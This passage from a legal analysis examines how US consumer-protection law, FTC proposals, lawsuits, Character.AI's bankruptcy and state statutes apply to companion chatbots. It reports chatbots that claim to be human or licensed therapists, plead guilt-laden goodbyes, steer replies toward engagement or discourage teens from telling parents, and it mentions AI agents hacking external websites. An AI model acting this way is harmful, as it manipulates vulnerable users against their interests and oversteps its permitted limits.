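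However, the analogy fails on the most important point, which is whether customers got what they thought they were buying. Customers of these dating sites wanted to meet a human being and paid to answer someone who did not exist, whereas people who subscribe to Replika know that they are buying conversation with an AI system, and they get it. The dating cases would apply fully to an app that mixed chatbots with human members or let users think that an employee was typing, but they apply much less clearly to a persona that its operator openly sells as software.

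### What if users know it is software?

An operator would therefore argue that it deceives no one, because its customers know they are talking to a chatbot and enjoy a fiction that some of them help to write. In its view, a regulator who treated every tender sentence as a factual claim would be making the same mistake as one who accused an actor of lying on stage. Many users would agree.

People who would say in a survey that a companion chatbot is software may not keep that in mind at two in the morning, when it remembers a dead parent's name and asks how they are coping. Since the FTC considers the overall impression, it can look beyond what users understood when they installed the app. But a user's strong feelings do not prove that the user believes something false. A useful check is whether the user would act differently if reminded that the persona is software. If not, it is hard to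 say that a mistake about the persona's nature influenced the decision.

Philosophers have debated the same problem with social robots. In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), Robert Sparrow argued that people can benefit much from a robot pet only if they delude themselves about their relationship with it, and that this self-delusion is wrong even if it makes them happy. Consumer law prohibits a comforting illusion only if a company's conduct is likely to mislead reasonable people in a way that affects their choices.

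John Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* (2020) draws a distinction that fits the law better. A robot can signal an inner state it lacks, such as affection, or conceal one it has, for example by turning its head away while another sensor keeps recording. Danaher considers concealment far more serious and calls it a form of betrayal. A companion chatbot's declaration of love is a false signal. If its operator has trained it to prolong conversations and has not told users, that is concealment.

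A stronger reply to the operator is that users may know the persona is software without knowing how the company chooses its words. A man might spend an evening talking to a friendly stranger in a bar and later learn that the bar pays her a commission on his drinks. He was right that she was human and good company, but he didn't know why she kept suggesting another round.

The FTC has long objected to hidden purposes of this kind. It found that encyclopedia salesmen deceived customers by misrepresenting why they had come to the door, even though the customers learned the truth before they bought anything. The FTC (2016) applied the same three-part test in a policy statement on advertisements that look like something else, such as news articles.

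People expect a business to want their custom, and they know that television series use cliffhangers to keep them watching. To show that an operator's silence about optimising for engagement is deceptive, the FTC would have to identify a false impression that the operator had created. Replika's slogan, "The AI companion who cares", could help the agency because it suggests a companion on the user's side, which an advertisement for endless entertainment does not.

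The other reply does not depend on false belief. The farewell experiments showed that pressure can keep people in a conversation even when they know they are talking to a chatbot. Describing the product more accurately would not protect them, so deception is the wrong charge. An unfairness charge would cover pressure, but the FTC would have to prove injury.

### The 2026 proposal on steering AI output

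On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement about AI companies that secretly steer their systems' output. The commissioners voted 2–0 and set a July 31 deadline for public comments (FTC, 2026). The statement mainly targets political bias, because an executive order of December 2025 had told the agency to explain how Section 5 applies when state laws require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. Its reasoning also raises the question of whether secretly steering output toward engagement is deceptive.

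The FTC argues that AI companies have marketed their systems, openly or by implication, as producing the best output they can within technical limits. According to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the FTC adds that consumers have come to trust these systems on subjects that include personal relationships, and reasonably expect them to pursue the user's objective. A company that deliberately steers the output towards some other objective without saying so is therefore likely to deceive them. Under this argument, errors that result from technical limitations, such as invented facts, are not deceptive.

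The company's motive doesn't matter under the FTC's proposal. According to Reed Smith (2026), the FTC's list of reasons a company might steer its system includes making a profit, shaping public opinion and complying with state law. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, describes the proposal as covering undisclosed "ideological or other objectives". Read literally, that phrase includes keeping users in the chat.

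Suppose a student tells her companion chatbot that she must be asleep by eleven because she has an exam. At eleven she says goodnight. The app selects replies by predicted engagement, as Chai's published method does, and sends one that raises an intriguing new subject. It selected that reply to keep her engaged, even though she had said she needed to sleep. If the operator had not told her that it selects replies this way, this would be deception under the FTC's reasoning.

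Most conversations are harder to judge. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) objects that the FTC asks whether a company intentionally produced a worse output to serve another objective, although most requests have no agreed best output for comparison. It also points out that models tend to flatter because users like flattery, so it is unclear whether training a model to resist this overrides users' wishes or serves them. The same uncertainty applies to companion chatbots, because the reply that keeps a user talking may also be the one they enjoy most, and someone who opens the app on an empty evening may want to keep talking.

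Accuracy is also a poor measure of a conversation between a user and a persona. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, notes that accuracy suits some systems much better than others, such as those that classify medical images against known answers. When a persona says "I missed you", there is no known answer to check it against. The FTC seems to allow for exceptions, since TechFreedom (2026) quotes it as calling truth and accuracy implicit objectives only "in many cases".

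The FTC would also need to prove what each company had promised. Sayyed (2026) argues in comments on the proposal that the agency has built one industry-wide promise from the marketing of very different companies. If a claim is not reasonably clear from an advertisement itself, the FTC normally needs evidence of how consumers understand the advertisement. Sayyed regards slogans such as "truth-seeking AI companion", used by xAI for its chatbot Grok, as puffery. Operators could make the same argument about "The AI companion who cares". A survey of new subscribers could show whether they take such a slogan as a promise about how the chatbot will treat them.

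A company can avoid deceiving users by disclosing its objective. According to PPC Land (2026), a line in the terms of service would not be enough, nor would a notice that appears once and is afterward found only in fine print. The further a product departs from what people expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice has to be. An app that permanently displayed "We choose replies that keep you talking" would probably satisfy the FTC, even if it kept choosing replies that way.

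The Federal Register lists the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal, and no final version appears to have followed by early December 2026. Even a final version would not create new duties. The law firm BCLP (2026) describes a policy statement as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. The FTC could also bring a case about hidden engagement training without the statement, because the argument rests on the 1983 test. The proposal would help such a case mainly by showing that the agency's current leadership accepts that a company can deceive people through the objective it trains a model to pursue.

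### Five lines put to the tests

Whether a persona is deceptive depends on what it writes, so the table assesses specific lines. It assumes that the user is an adult and that the app openly labels its companions as AI. No federal court appears to have ruled on any of these lines under Section 5, so the entries are predictions.

| Line | Deceptive? | Unfair? |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a real person" | Yes, if the user sincerely wants to know | Possibly, if the user loses money because of it |
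| "I am a licensed therapist" | Yes, outside an obvious role-play | Possibly, if it puts the user's health at risk |
| A paid message promised as intimate | Yes, if the message is not what the app promised | Usually not |
| "I love you" | Usually not | Usually not |
| "I will be sad if you go" | Hard to prove | Yes, if it keeps enough people paying |

A chatbot that says "I am a real person" is making an explicit and false factual claim, which the FTC would presume is material. The operator's best defence is context. If a user has set up a detective story and asks a suspect whether he is real, "of course I am" is part of the story. If the same user stops and asks, "Seriously, is there a person typing this?", the same answer is a false claim about the product. A notice at the top of the screen would help the operator, but less so if the chatbot contradicts it when asked directly. The case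 is harder when the transcript doesn't show whether the user was still playing. An operator would be unwise to rely on that ambiguity, because misleading a significant minority of users is enough to make a practice deceptive.

A persona's claim "I am a licensed therapist" can reasonably be taken to mean that a qualified professional or a licensing body vouches for its advice, even by a user who knows that the persona is software and might be expected to realise that it cannot hold a licence. That meaning is also false, and because it concerns health, the FTC would presume that it matters to users. The agency has already acted against a similar claim in its January 2025 order against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer" (cited by Inside Privacy).

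*Groups urge FTC, state AGs to investigate AI therapy bots* (Marx, 2025) reports that in June 2025 consumer, labour and privacy organisations asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate therapy chatbots as both unfair and deceptive. The unfairness argument could help where someone puts off real treatment because of the chatbot. The operator might respond that a user wrote the character, which could make it harder to show that the company itself made the deceptive claim. That defence would be weak if the company had promoted the character or knew that people were using it for therapy.

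Suppose a free user sees a blurred message with the caption "Mia has sent you something private" and must subscribe to read it. This closely resembles JDI's business, which showed users an expression of interest and charged them to reply, except that here the customer knows Mia is not a woman. If the user doesn't get what the caption promised, because the message is a bland greeting or didn't exist until the user paid, the company has misdescribed something it was selling. The FTC could bring that case without arguing that simulated affection is itself deceptive.

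If a user pays for an intimate message and receives the kind the app advertised, the app has probably not deceived them. Sending the same message to thousands of others matters only if the app implied that it was personal. An unfairness claim adds little when the user is an adult who wanted the message and got it at the stated price.

Most users who choose a romantic companion have asked for it to say "I love you," or something close to it. If they take the statement as part of a fiction, it does not mislead them. Some will take it as a report of a real feeling, and the FTC would then have to show that these users are a significant minority and that their interpretation is reasonable, which would require a survey. In a case about crafts sold in Alaska, the agency dismissed its own complaint because it had no evidence that buyers assumed local people had made the crafts by hand.

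The FTC could challenge a persona's claim to feel love without settling whether machines are conscious. A company must have a reasonable basis for any objective claim about its product, and a claim without one can be deceptive. An operator has no test results showing that its persona feels love. The argument would be strongest if a user sincerely asked whether the feeling was real and the chatbot replied that it was not an act. It would also be stronger if the company aimed the app at children, since the FTC would then consider what an ordinary child believes. In the usual case, though, an adult has chosen the fiction, enjoys it and can stop, so "I love you" is neither deceptive nor unfair.

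**"I will be sad if you go"** raises the same problems of proof as "I love you" when treated as a statement about the persona's feelings. But it is also a request to stay, and it may influence users who do not believe it. Unfairness is therefore a better charge than deception, but only in some situations. At the end of an ordinary chat, the harm is too small to meet the FTC's standard for substantial injury, even if the tactic is unpleasant. In the farewell experiment, replies of this kind extended chats by less than half a minute on average.

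The same plea can cost users money if it appears when they try to cancel a subscription. An agency could add up the payments of everyone who tried to cancel, saw the plea and stayed. It would still have to show that the plea caused them to stay, and that people attached to the persona could not reasonably ignore it. The best evidence would be an experiment in which the operator showed some cancelling customers the plea and others a plain confirmation. If many more of the first group kept paying and then cancelled a month or two later, that would suggest that the plea had delayed a decision they had already made. The operator could point to little benefit that would offset the harm, since it could let customers go kindly without making the companionship it sells any worse.

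## What have US regulators and courts done so far?

As of early December 2026, the FTC had not announced a case over a companion chatbot's simulated affection, and no lawsuit about one appears to have reached a verdict. Families and state attorneys general, who enforce consumer law in their own states, have gone further than the FTC. In one mother's lawsuit, a court ruled that several of her claims could go ahead, and the parties then settled. No judge has yet assessed most of the other claims.

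### The complaint against Replika

On January 28, 2025, the advocacy groups Encode, the Young People's Alliance and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the FTC to investigate Luka, the company behind Replika. Encode says the complaint concerns both deceptive and unfair practices. Anyone can send the FTC such a request, and the agency is free to ignore it. The FTC Act gives private parties no right to sue, so the groups could not take Luka to court under it themselves.

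According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), Luka's advertising for Replika promised relief from loneliness and relationship problems without clinical evidence, and made unsupported claims about language teaching and financial coaching. The groups also accuse Luka of misstating scientific research and inventing users for its testimonials, some of which displayed real people's social media handles. They say several advertisements targeted teenagers, although Replika is for adults only.

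The FTC could investigate these conventional charges without deciding anything about simulated affection. It would compare the health claims with Luka's evidence and ask who wrote the testimonials. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has also banned testimonials from people who do not exist, with civil penalties for companies that knowingly break it.

The other part of the complaint concerns the product. *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) reports that the complaint alleges, among other tactics, that companions send blurred "romantic" images that lead to an offer for the premium version when tapped, and that they suggest upgrading at emotionally or sexually charged moments. Chow also cites a 2023 study in which Replika companions gave users presents and raised the subject of confessing love, and some users became attached within two weeks. Sam Hiner, director of the Young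 People's Alliance, calls this "love-bombing".

The groups also argue more broadly that Replika's human-like design is itself deceptive and leads people into unhealthy attachments to commercial software "masquerading as a mechanism for human-to-human relationship". This is the hardest part of the complaint to prove, because most users know that Replika is software. The blurred image is a better target, because the FTC can treat it as an ordinary sales claim.

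Replika did not respond to Chow's requests for comment, and the FTC does not appear to have taken any public action against Luka since. Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chairman that month, had already shown some reluctance about such cases. In a 2024 statement on targeted advertising, he wrote that regulators should avoid "creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". His objection applies to the argument about attachment but not to invented testimonials.

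### What the FTC asked seven companies

On January 16, 2025, twelve days before the Replika complaint, the FTC referred a complaint about My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat, to the Justice Department. EPIC's *Federal Trade Commission Refers Complaint to the Justice Department* (2025) reports that the agency had found reason to believe Snap was violating or about to violate the law. The FTC cited a risk of harm to children but gave no details of its investigation. No public lawsuit appears to have followed.

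In September 2025, under Ferguson, the agency chose to study the industry instead. It voted 3–0 to send orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Character Technologies, which operates Character.AI, was the only one of the seven whose main business was companion chatbots. The study will not directly examine Luka, the company in the Replika complaint, or Chai Research, the company that has published most about training for engagement, because neither received an order.

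The FTC issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had called for such a study after reports of alarming exchanges between companion chatbots and young users. She also cited reports that employees may have warned their companies about releasing the chatbots without enough protection for these users.

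According to the FTC, the companies had to explain how they make money from engagement, generate replies, and develop and approve characters. They also had to describe how they test for harm, enforce age limits and use the personal information in conversations. DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the questions on money cover subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. The FTC also asked about features meant to make people use a chatbot more often or for longer.

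If companies answer fully, the FTC could get the internal records that outside researchers lack. A company can petition the FTC to narrow or cancel an order, and the agency can ask a federal court to enforce one. The public may still learn little about any particular company, because FTC staff reports of this kind often describe what "most companies" do without naming them.

DLA Piper notes that such studies usually end in a staff report and often take years. In June 2026, Ferguson told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the report was still to come and would inform both legislators and the agency's enforcement. He signalled that the FTC would take a cautious approach first. The agency does not appear to have published the report or announced a case resulting from the study by early December.

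### The wider inquiry of 2026

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed a separate investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, which it had opened that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Unlike the 2025 study, this is a law enforcement investigation. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) cites an ABC News report that the agency is looking into allegations of unfair or deceptive acts.

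The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic may not cover companion chatbots. The Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) mentions the inquiry alongside incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked external websites. The FTC declined to give details, and neither CBS nor ABC identified specific conduct under investigation. Counting the inquiry as action against simulated attachment would therefore be wrong.

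### The death of Sewell Setzer and the Garcia ruling

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had formed a romantic and sexual relationship with a Character.AI character modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida. Character.AI called the death a "tragic situation" and promised more safety features for minors.

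The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, but on May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims continue. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death or whether anyone had deceived him.

Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a dangerously defective product even if it was not careless. The law traditionally covers physical goods such as cars and ladders. Courts have been reluctant to extend it to ideas, so a reader who follows bad advice in a book generally cannot sue the publisher for selling a defective product. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service and that the alleged harm came from the content of conversations.

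Conway treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia alleged that the app failed to check users' ages and gave them no way to report harmful conversations. The ruling let her pursue claims for defective design and failure to warn. Conway also allowed an ordinary negligence claim, which would have required Garcia to prove that the company had been careless.

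This distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check but hard to apply to a persona. Suppose a character tells a boy that it cannot live without him. The sentence is expression, but the operator may have trained the model to produce sentences that keep users talking, and that training is a design decision. A court could treat a claim over the sentence as being about the app or about the words. The ruling does not settle which, and the case ended before Conway had to decide.

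**Deceptive practices.** Garcia also sued under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, alleging that Character.AI's characters presented themselves as real people and, in some cases, as licensed therapists. Conway allowed this claim to continue too. The ruling matters beyond Florida because the state's law requires courts to give great weight to how the FTC and federal courts interpret the FTC Act. It therefore comes close to testing whether, under federal principles, it is deceptive for a chatbot to claim to be a real person or a licensed therapist.

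The surviving deception claim concerned false statements about identity and credentials. Conway did not hold that a chatbot deceives its users by declaring love, or that a company must disclose that it trains its chatbots for engagement. Operators can respond to the ruling by stopping characters from claiming to be human or professionally qualified, without changing the rest of the persona.

Garcia also sued Google, alleging that it had supplied technology for Character.AI and knew of the dangers. Google maintained that the two companies were separate, but Conway allowed claims that it had made a component of the product and had aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing. If other courts agree, a large company that provides a model or computing power to a small operator could share the operator's liability, which would matter most to families when the operator has little money.

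Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She also declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. This second ruling is relevant to the constitutional challenges to state laws.

In January 2026, Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The lawsuits accused the platform of pushing teenagers to self-harm and suicide, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The parties did not publish the terms. The agreements compensated families without a trial, so no jury weighed the evidence on what caused the deaths and injuries, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges may follow her ruling but do not have to.

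### What the state attorneys general allege

In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to 13 technology companies about chatbots' conversations with children, warning that they would hold the companies accountable. The letter is not binding, but attorneys general can sue under state consumer protection laws, which usually allow civil penalties for a first violation. The FTC Act generally does not, so an operator can have more to lose in a first case brought by a state than in one brought by the FTC.

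Several states had already begun investigating Character.AI after the 2024 lawsuit over Sewell's death, according to *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026). Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders in state court on January 8, 2026, just after news of the family settlements. A private settlement does not stop a state from suing over the same conduct, because the state acts for the public, not the family.

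Pennsylvania took a different route through its State Board of Medicine, which filed a petition against Character.AI in May 2026, according to *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026). A medical board controls who may practise medicine, so it can object to a chatbot that poses as a doctor without proving that any patient believed it. The groups that complained to the FTC about therapy chatbots in June 2025 had likewise accused Character.AI and Meta of the "unlicensed practice of medicine", as 404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say* reports. This approach works only for characters that claim a licensed profession, which excludes those that claim only to be a girlfriend.

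States have also sued over general assistants. Florida has a suit against OpenAI, and on October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own state courts under general consumer protection laws. These eight states also accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that endangers the community's health or safety, according to *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

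The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and imitate compassion, which led users to trust it. They say it then reinforced users' delusions, gave them dangerous medical advice or coached them to hurt themselves or others. Iowa describes this as preying on vulnerable people while pretending to be compassionate (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona also alleges that the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities.

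The states' argument is more cautious than the one against Replika. The groups that complained about Replika regard the attachment itself as the injury. The states can point to bad advice, or to a teenager who hid a crisis, and use the imitated compassion to explain why the user listened. They also say OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety. Because that claim concerns what the company told customers, a court could accept it without deciding whether a chatbot's sympathy is deceptive.

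The approach is limited for anyone mainly concerned with attachment, because it doesn't fit cases like a lonely adult who receives no dangerous advice but pays for another year because the persona pleads with him. The suits also cover much more than companionship. According to Stanciuc, the states complain about OpenAI's agents hacking other companies, and they want to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can show that they are safe. They are also seeking penalties, damages and orders that would change how ChatGPT works.

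Pointing to its protections for teenagers, OpenAI told the Associated Press that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, that minors need a parent's permission, and that teenage users spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. This average gives little information about the heaviest users, who are more likely to be in trouble. If 95 teenagers spent 5 minutes a day with the chatbot and 5 spent three hours, the average would be just under 14 minutes.

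In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram, ending a trial about social media addiction. The settlement, which also required changes to the product, is encouraging for the states, but it set no legal precedent for chatbots. The evidence from feeds and notifications also may not apply to a persona's replies.

### Which theories have courts accepted?

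The table shows how far each argument had got by early December 2026. "Allowed to continue" means Conway refused to dismiss the claim, not that anyone won.

| Argument | Who made it | Position |
|---|---|---|
| A companion app is a product, and its design can be defective | Garcia | Allowed to continue, then settled |
| Characters that claim to be human or licensed are deceptive | Garcia | Allowed to continue, then settled |
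| A technology supplier can share the operator's liability | Garcia | Allowed to continue, then settled |
| The company intentionally inflicted emotional distress | Garcia | Dismissed |
| A design that creates emotional dependence is deceptive | Groups complaining about Replika | No public response from the FTC |
| Imitated compassion wins trust that leads to harm | Eight states, against OpenAI | No ruling yet |
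| An unsafe chatbot is a public nuisance | Eight states, against OpenAI | No ruling yet |

Two other arguments also appear not to have reached a ruling: that an operator deceives users by concealing that it trains its chatbot for engagement, and that pleading with users as they cancel is unfair. Both concern the business model more directly than anything Conway decided, and both would require a plaintiff to obtain the operator's records. Settlements make that less likely, because a company that settles early may never have to produce its tests in open court.

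### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises how it deals with its debts, often by selling the business. Character Technologies' operating losses exceeded its revenue and are enough to explain the filing.

Legal trouble may have contributed to the company's failure. It must have spent money on settlements and lawyers, and it had barred minors from open-ended chats while under pressure over their safety. But the settlement amounts are secret, and the cases brought by Kentucky and Pennsylvania had produced no reported penalty. Nobody can yet say whether the company would have survived without the lawsuits. Its failure also does not show that companion chatbots cannot make money, since Chai reports higher revenue from fewer users.

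The company's most sensitive asset was its users' conversations. Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that any buyer would have to meet nine conditions. According to Rijo, these include:

- effective age checks;
- removing characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers;
- not training models on chats beyond what users had agreed to;
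- letting users opt out of advertising once for their whole account, not separately on each device.

A judge could write the nine conditions into the order approving the bankruptcy sale. They would then act as a form of product regulation, because the buyer would have to follow them even if no court had ruled on the underlying consumer claims. However, Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's draft contract for bidders contained none of them.

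The states and the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, also wanted a privacy ombudsman to give independent advice on whether the data could be sold and on what terms. Bankruptcy law requires an ombudsman when a sale would break the company's privacy promises. Character Technologies replied that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. On October 30, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not order it to, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). An operator can therefore weaken this protection years in advance by reserving the right to transfer chats in a policy that few users read.

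In mid-November the company chose an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm only days old. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the offer depended on a court order moving the chats without further consent from users, and that its privacy promises would end once the deal closed. Forty-two attorneys general moved to block the sale. Shannon accepted the bid as the start of an auction on condition that the company reveal who was behind it. The company named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

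Smirks and Pangs won the bankruptcy auction with a bid of over $32 million for Character.ai's brand, apps, models and other assets, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of the bid was in cash and that there were 21 million accounts. That is about $1.18 in cash per account, and the cash also paid for the brand and the models. Disney won a separate bid of $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and for some of its legal claims.

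Character Technologies denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says the chats will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and histories. Adult users have an interest in that, because the abrupt loss of a companion is one of the better-documented harms in this business. But the buyer doesn't need to train new models on old conversations or use them for advertising to keep the companions available, so the court could prohibit both uses and still allow the transfer.

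Under the announced terms, the buyer will not receive accounts or data belonging to anyone under 18. The states count 2.1 million US accounts whose holders said they were minors, and they warn that the company may have classified other children's data as adult data. If so, the sale would include the data of a 13-year-old who entered a false date of birth. Shannon was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete it around the end of the month.

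## What do the US state companion-chatbot laws require?

States have passed laws on companion chatbots before courts have settled how general consumer law applies to them. By September 1, 2026, twelve states had passed laws written for these products, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026): California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. California and New York have each since added a second, stricter law. Legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

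The earliest laws mainly require operators to tell users that a chatbot is not human. Later ones also limit what a persona may say and which features an app may have, but almost all of these design rules protect only minors, while adults mostly get notices. All twelve states also require a suicide protocol, under which the operator must have a way to detect when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm and refer that person to a crisis service.

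### New York's first law and California's SB 243

New York's first law took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), an operator must tell every user, in writing or aloud, that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must give this notice at the start of an interaction, but need not do so more than once a day, and must repeat it at least every three hours if the conversation continues. Someone who opens the app ten times a day for half an hour each time may therefore get only one notice. The law doesn't regulate what the persona says next, so a chatbot that then claimed to be human would breach only general consumer law, if any.

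California's governor signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a notice to adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking that the chatbot is human. An app that openly sells AI companions can argue that it never has to give one. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it has three further duties:

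- to tell the user that they are interacting with AI;
- to remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

The operator must also warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. From July 2027, it must file an annual report with the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how often it has referred users to crisis services.

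SB 243 nearly required companies to limit chatbot features that encourage heavier use. A California Assembly committee analysis from July 2025 describes a duty to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving "rewards to a user at unpredictable intervals" or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Unpredictable rewards make slot machines hard to stop playing. A daily reward like Linky's arrives on schedule, so it might not have broken the first part of this rule, but the second part was very broad. A company that picks replies by predicted engagement, as Chai's published method does, would have struggled to show that it was taking reasonable steps to avoid encouraging more use.

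The July 3, 2025 version of the bill still contained the duty, which the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025) summarises as a limit on "engagement-maximizing strategies that manipulate users emotionally". That version also required notices before every interaction and every three hours. By September 4, the legislative summary no longer included the engagement limit, and the notice was required only if a reasonable person would be misled. Trade organisations including TechNet had opposed the bill, but the legislative summaries do not explain the change.

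The deleted rule would have protected adults as well as minors. The later laws in California, New York, Oregon and Washington set similar limits, but only for minors.

### Washington and Oregon turn to design

Washington and Oregon both enacted companion-chatbot laws in March 2026 that take effect on January 1, 2027 (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Washington has the stricter notice rules, which require operators to tell every user that the chatbot is artificial at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours, or every hour for minors (Washington State Legislature, *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225*, 2026). Gluck suggests that some operators may give everyone hourly notices to avoid running two schedules (*Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

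Operators in Washington must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, including when a user asks, or from producing anything else that conflicts with the notice. This rule covers adults too, and Tobey and colleagues say it goes further than any other state's. The law makes no exception for role-play, so an operator could face legal trouble if a chatbot playing a suspect in a detective story insists that it is real, and perhaps also if a persona describes what it ate for lunch.

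If the operator knows that a user is a minor, or directs the chatbot to minors, it must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques". The law defines these as techniques that cause the chatbot "to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user", and lists eight:

1. reminding or prompting the user "to return for emotional support or companionship";
2. "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use";
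3. "mimicking romantic partnership or building romantic bonds";
4. simulating "emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when the user wants to end a conversation, cut down or delete the account;
5. promoting "isolation from family or friends" or exclusive reliance on the chatbot for emotional support;
6. encouraging minors to "withhold information from parents or other trusted adults";
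7. statements designed to "discourage taking breaks" or suggest that the minor needs to return often;
8. asking for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship".

The fourth technique closely matches the emotional neglect that De Freitas's team found in chatbots' replies to farewells, such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" The type of reply that kept people longest in that research hinted at something worth staying for, such as "I took a selfie today." It is harder to classify because it expresses neither distress nor guilt. A regulator would have to treat it as a way of discouraging breaks or rely on the general definition, which is possible because the list is not exhaustive.

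Oregon's law relies more on what a chatbot is for and less on a long list. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires a notice to adults on roughly California's terms, when a reasonable person would believe that they were talking to a human. Minors must always get the notice, along with a reminder every three hours to take a break. The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from doing three things to a minor:

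- delivering rewards or affirmations, on a variable schedule or otherwise, in order to reinforce behaviour or maximise the time the minor spends with it;
- answering a wish to leave, cut down or delete the account with simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment, or otherwise trying to arouse "guilt or sympathy";
- making a material misrepresentation about its "identity, capabilities or training data".

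The rule on rewards is close to the one California dropped, and unlike Washington's list, it mentions rewards explicitly. Whether an operator violates it depends on the operator's purpose, which internal documents could prove more easily than a transcript could. The rule on misrepresentation would apply to a chatbot that misrepresented its training data, but it does not mention the purpose of the training. None of these laws requires an operator to tell users that it selects or trains replies to keep them talking.

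Oregon also requires operators to prevent statements to minors that would lead a reasonable person to believe that they are interacting with another human. The law's examples include claims to be sentient, simulated emotional dependence and simulated romantic interest. This drafting has a weakness, because an operator could argue that "I love you" breaks the rule only if it makes the chatbot seem human, which is doubtful in an app with a permanent AI label. A court might answer that the legislature listed simulated romantic interest because it considered such statements misleading in themselves.

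The states also differ in what an operator must know before its duties to minors begin. California's SB 243 requires actual knowledge that a user is a minor. Washington's law also covers chatbots directed to minors, but doesn't define the phrase. Oregon's includes operators with "reason to believe" that a user is a minor, and Gluck reads this as requiring them to act on signals such as behaviour or context. If a user keeps mentioning her ninth-grade homework, an operator in Oregon could hardly ignore it, while one in California could argue that it did not actually know her age.

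### The other laws of 2026

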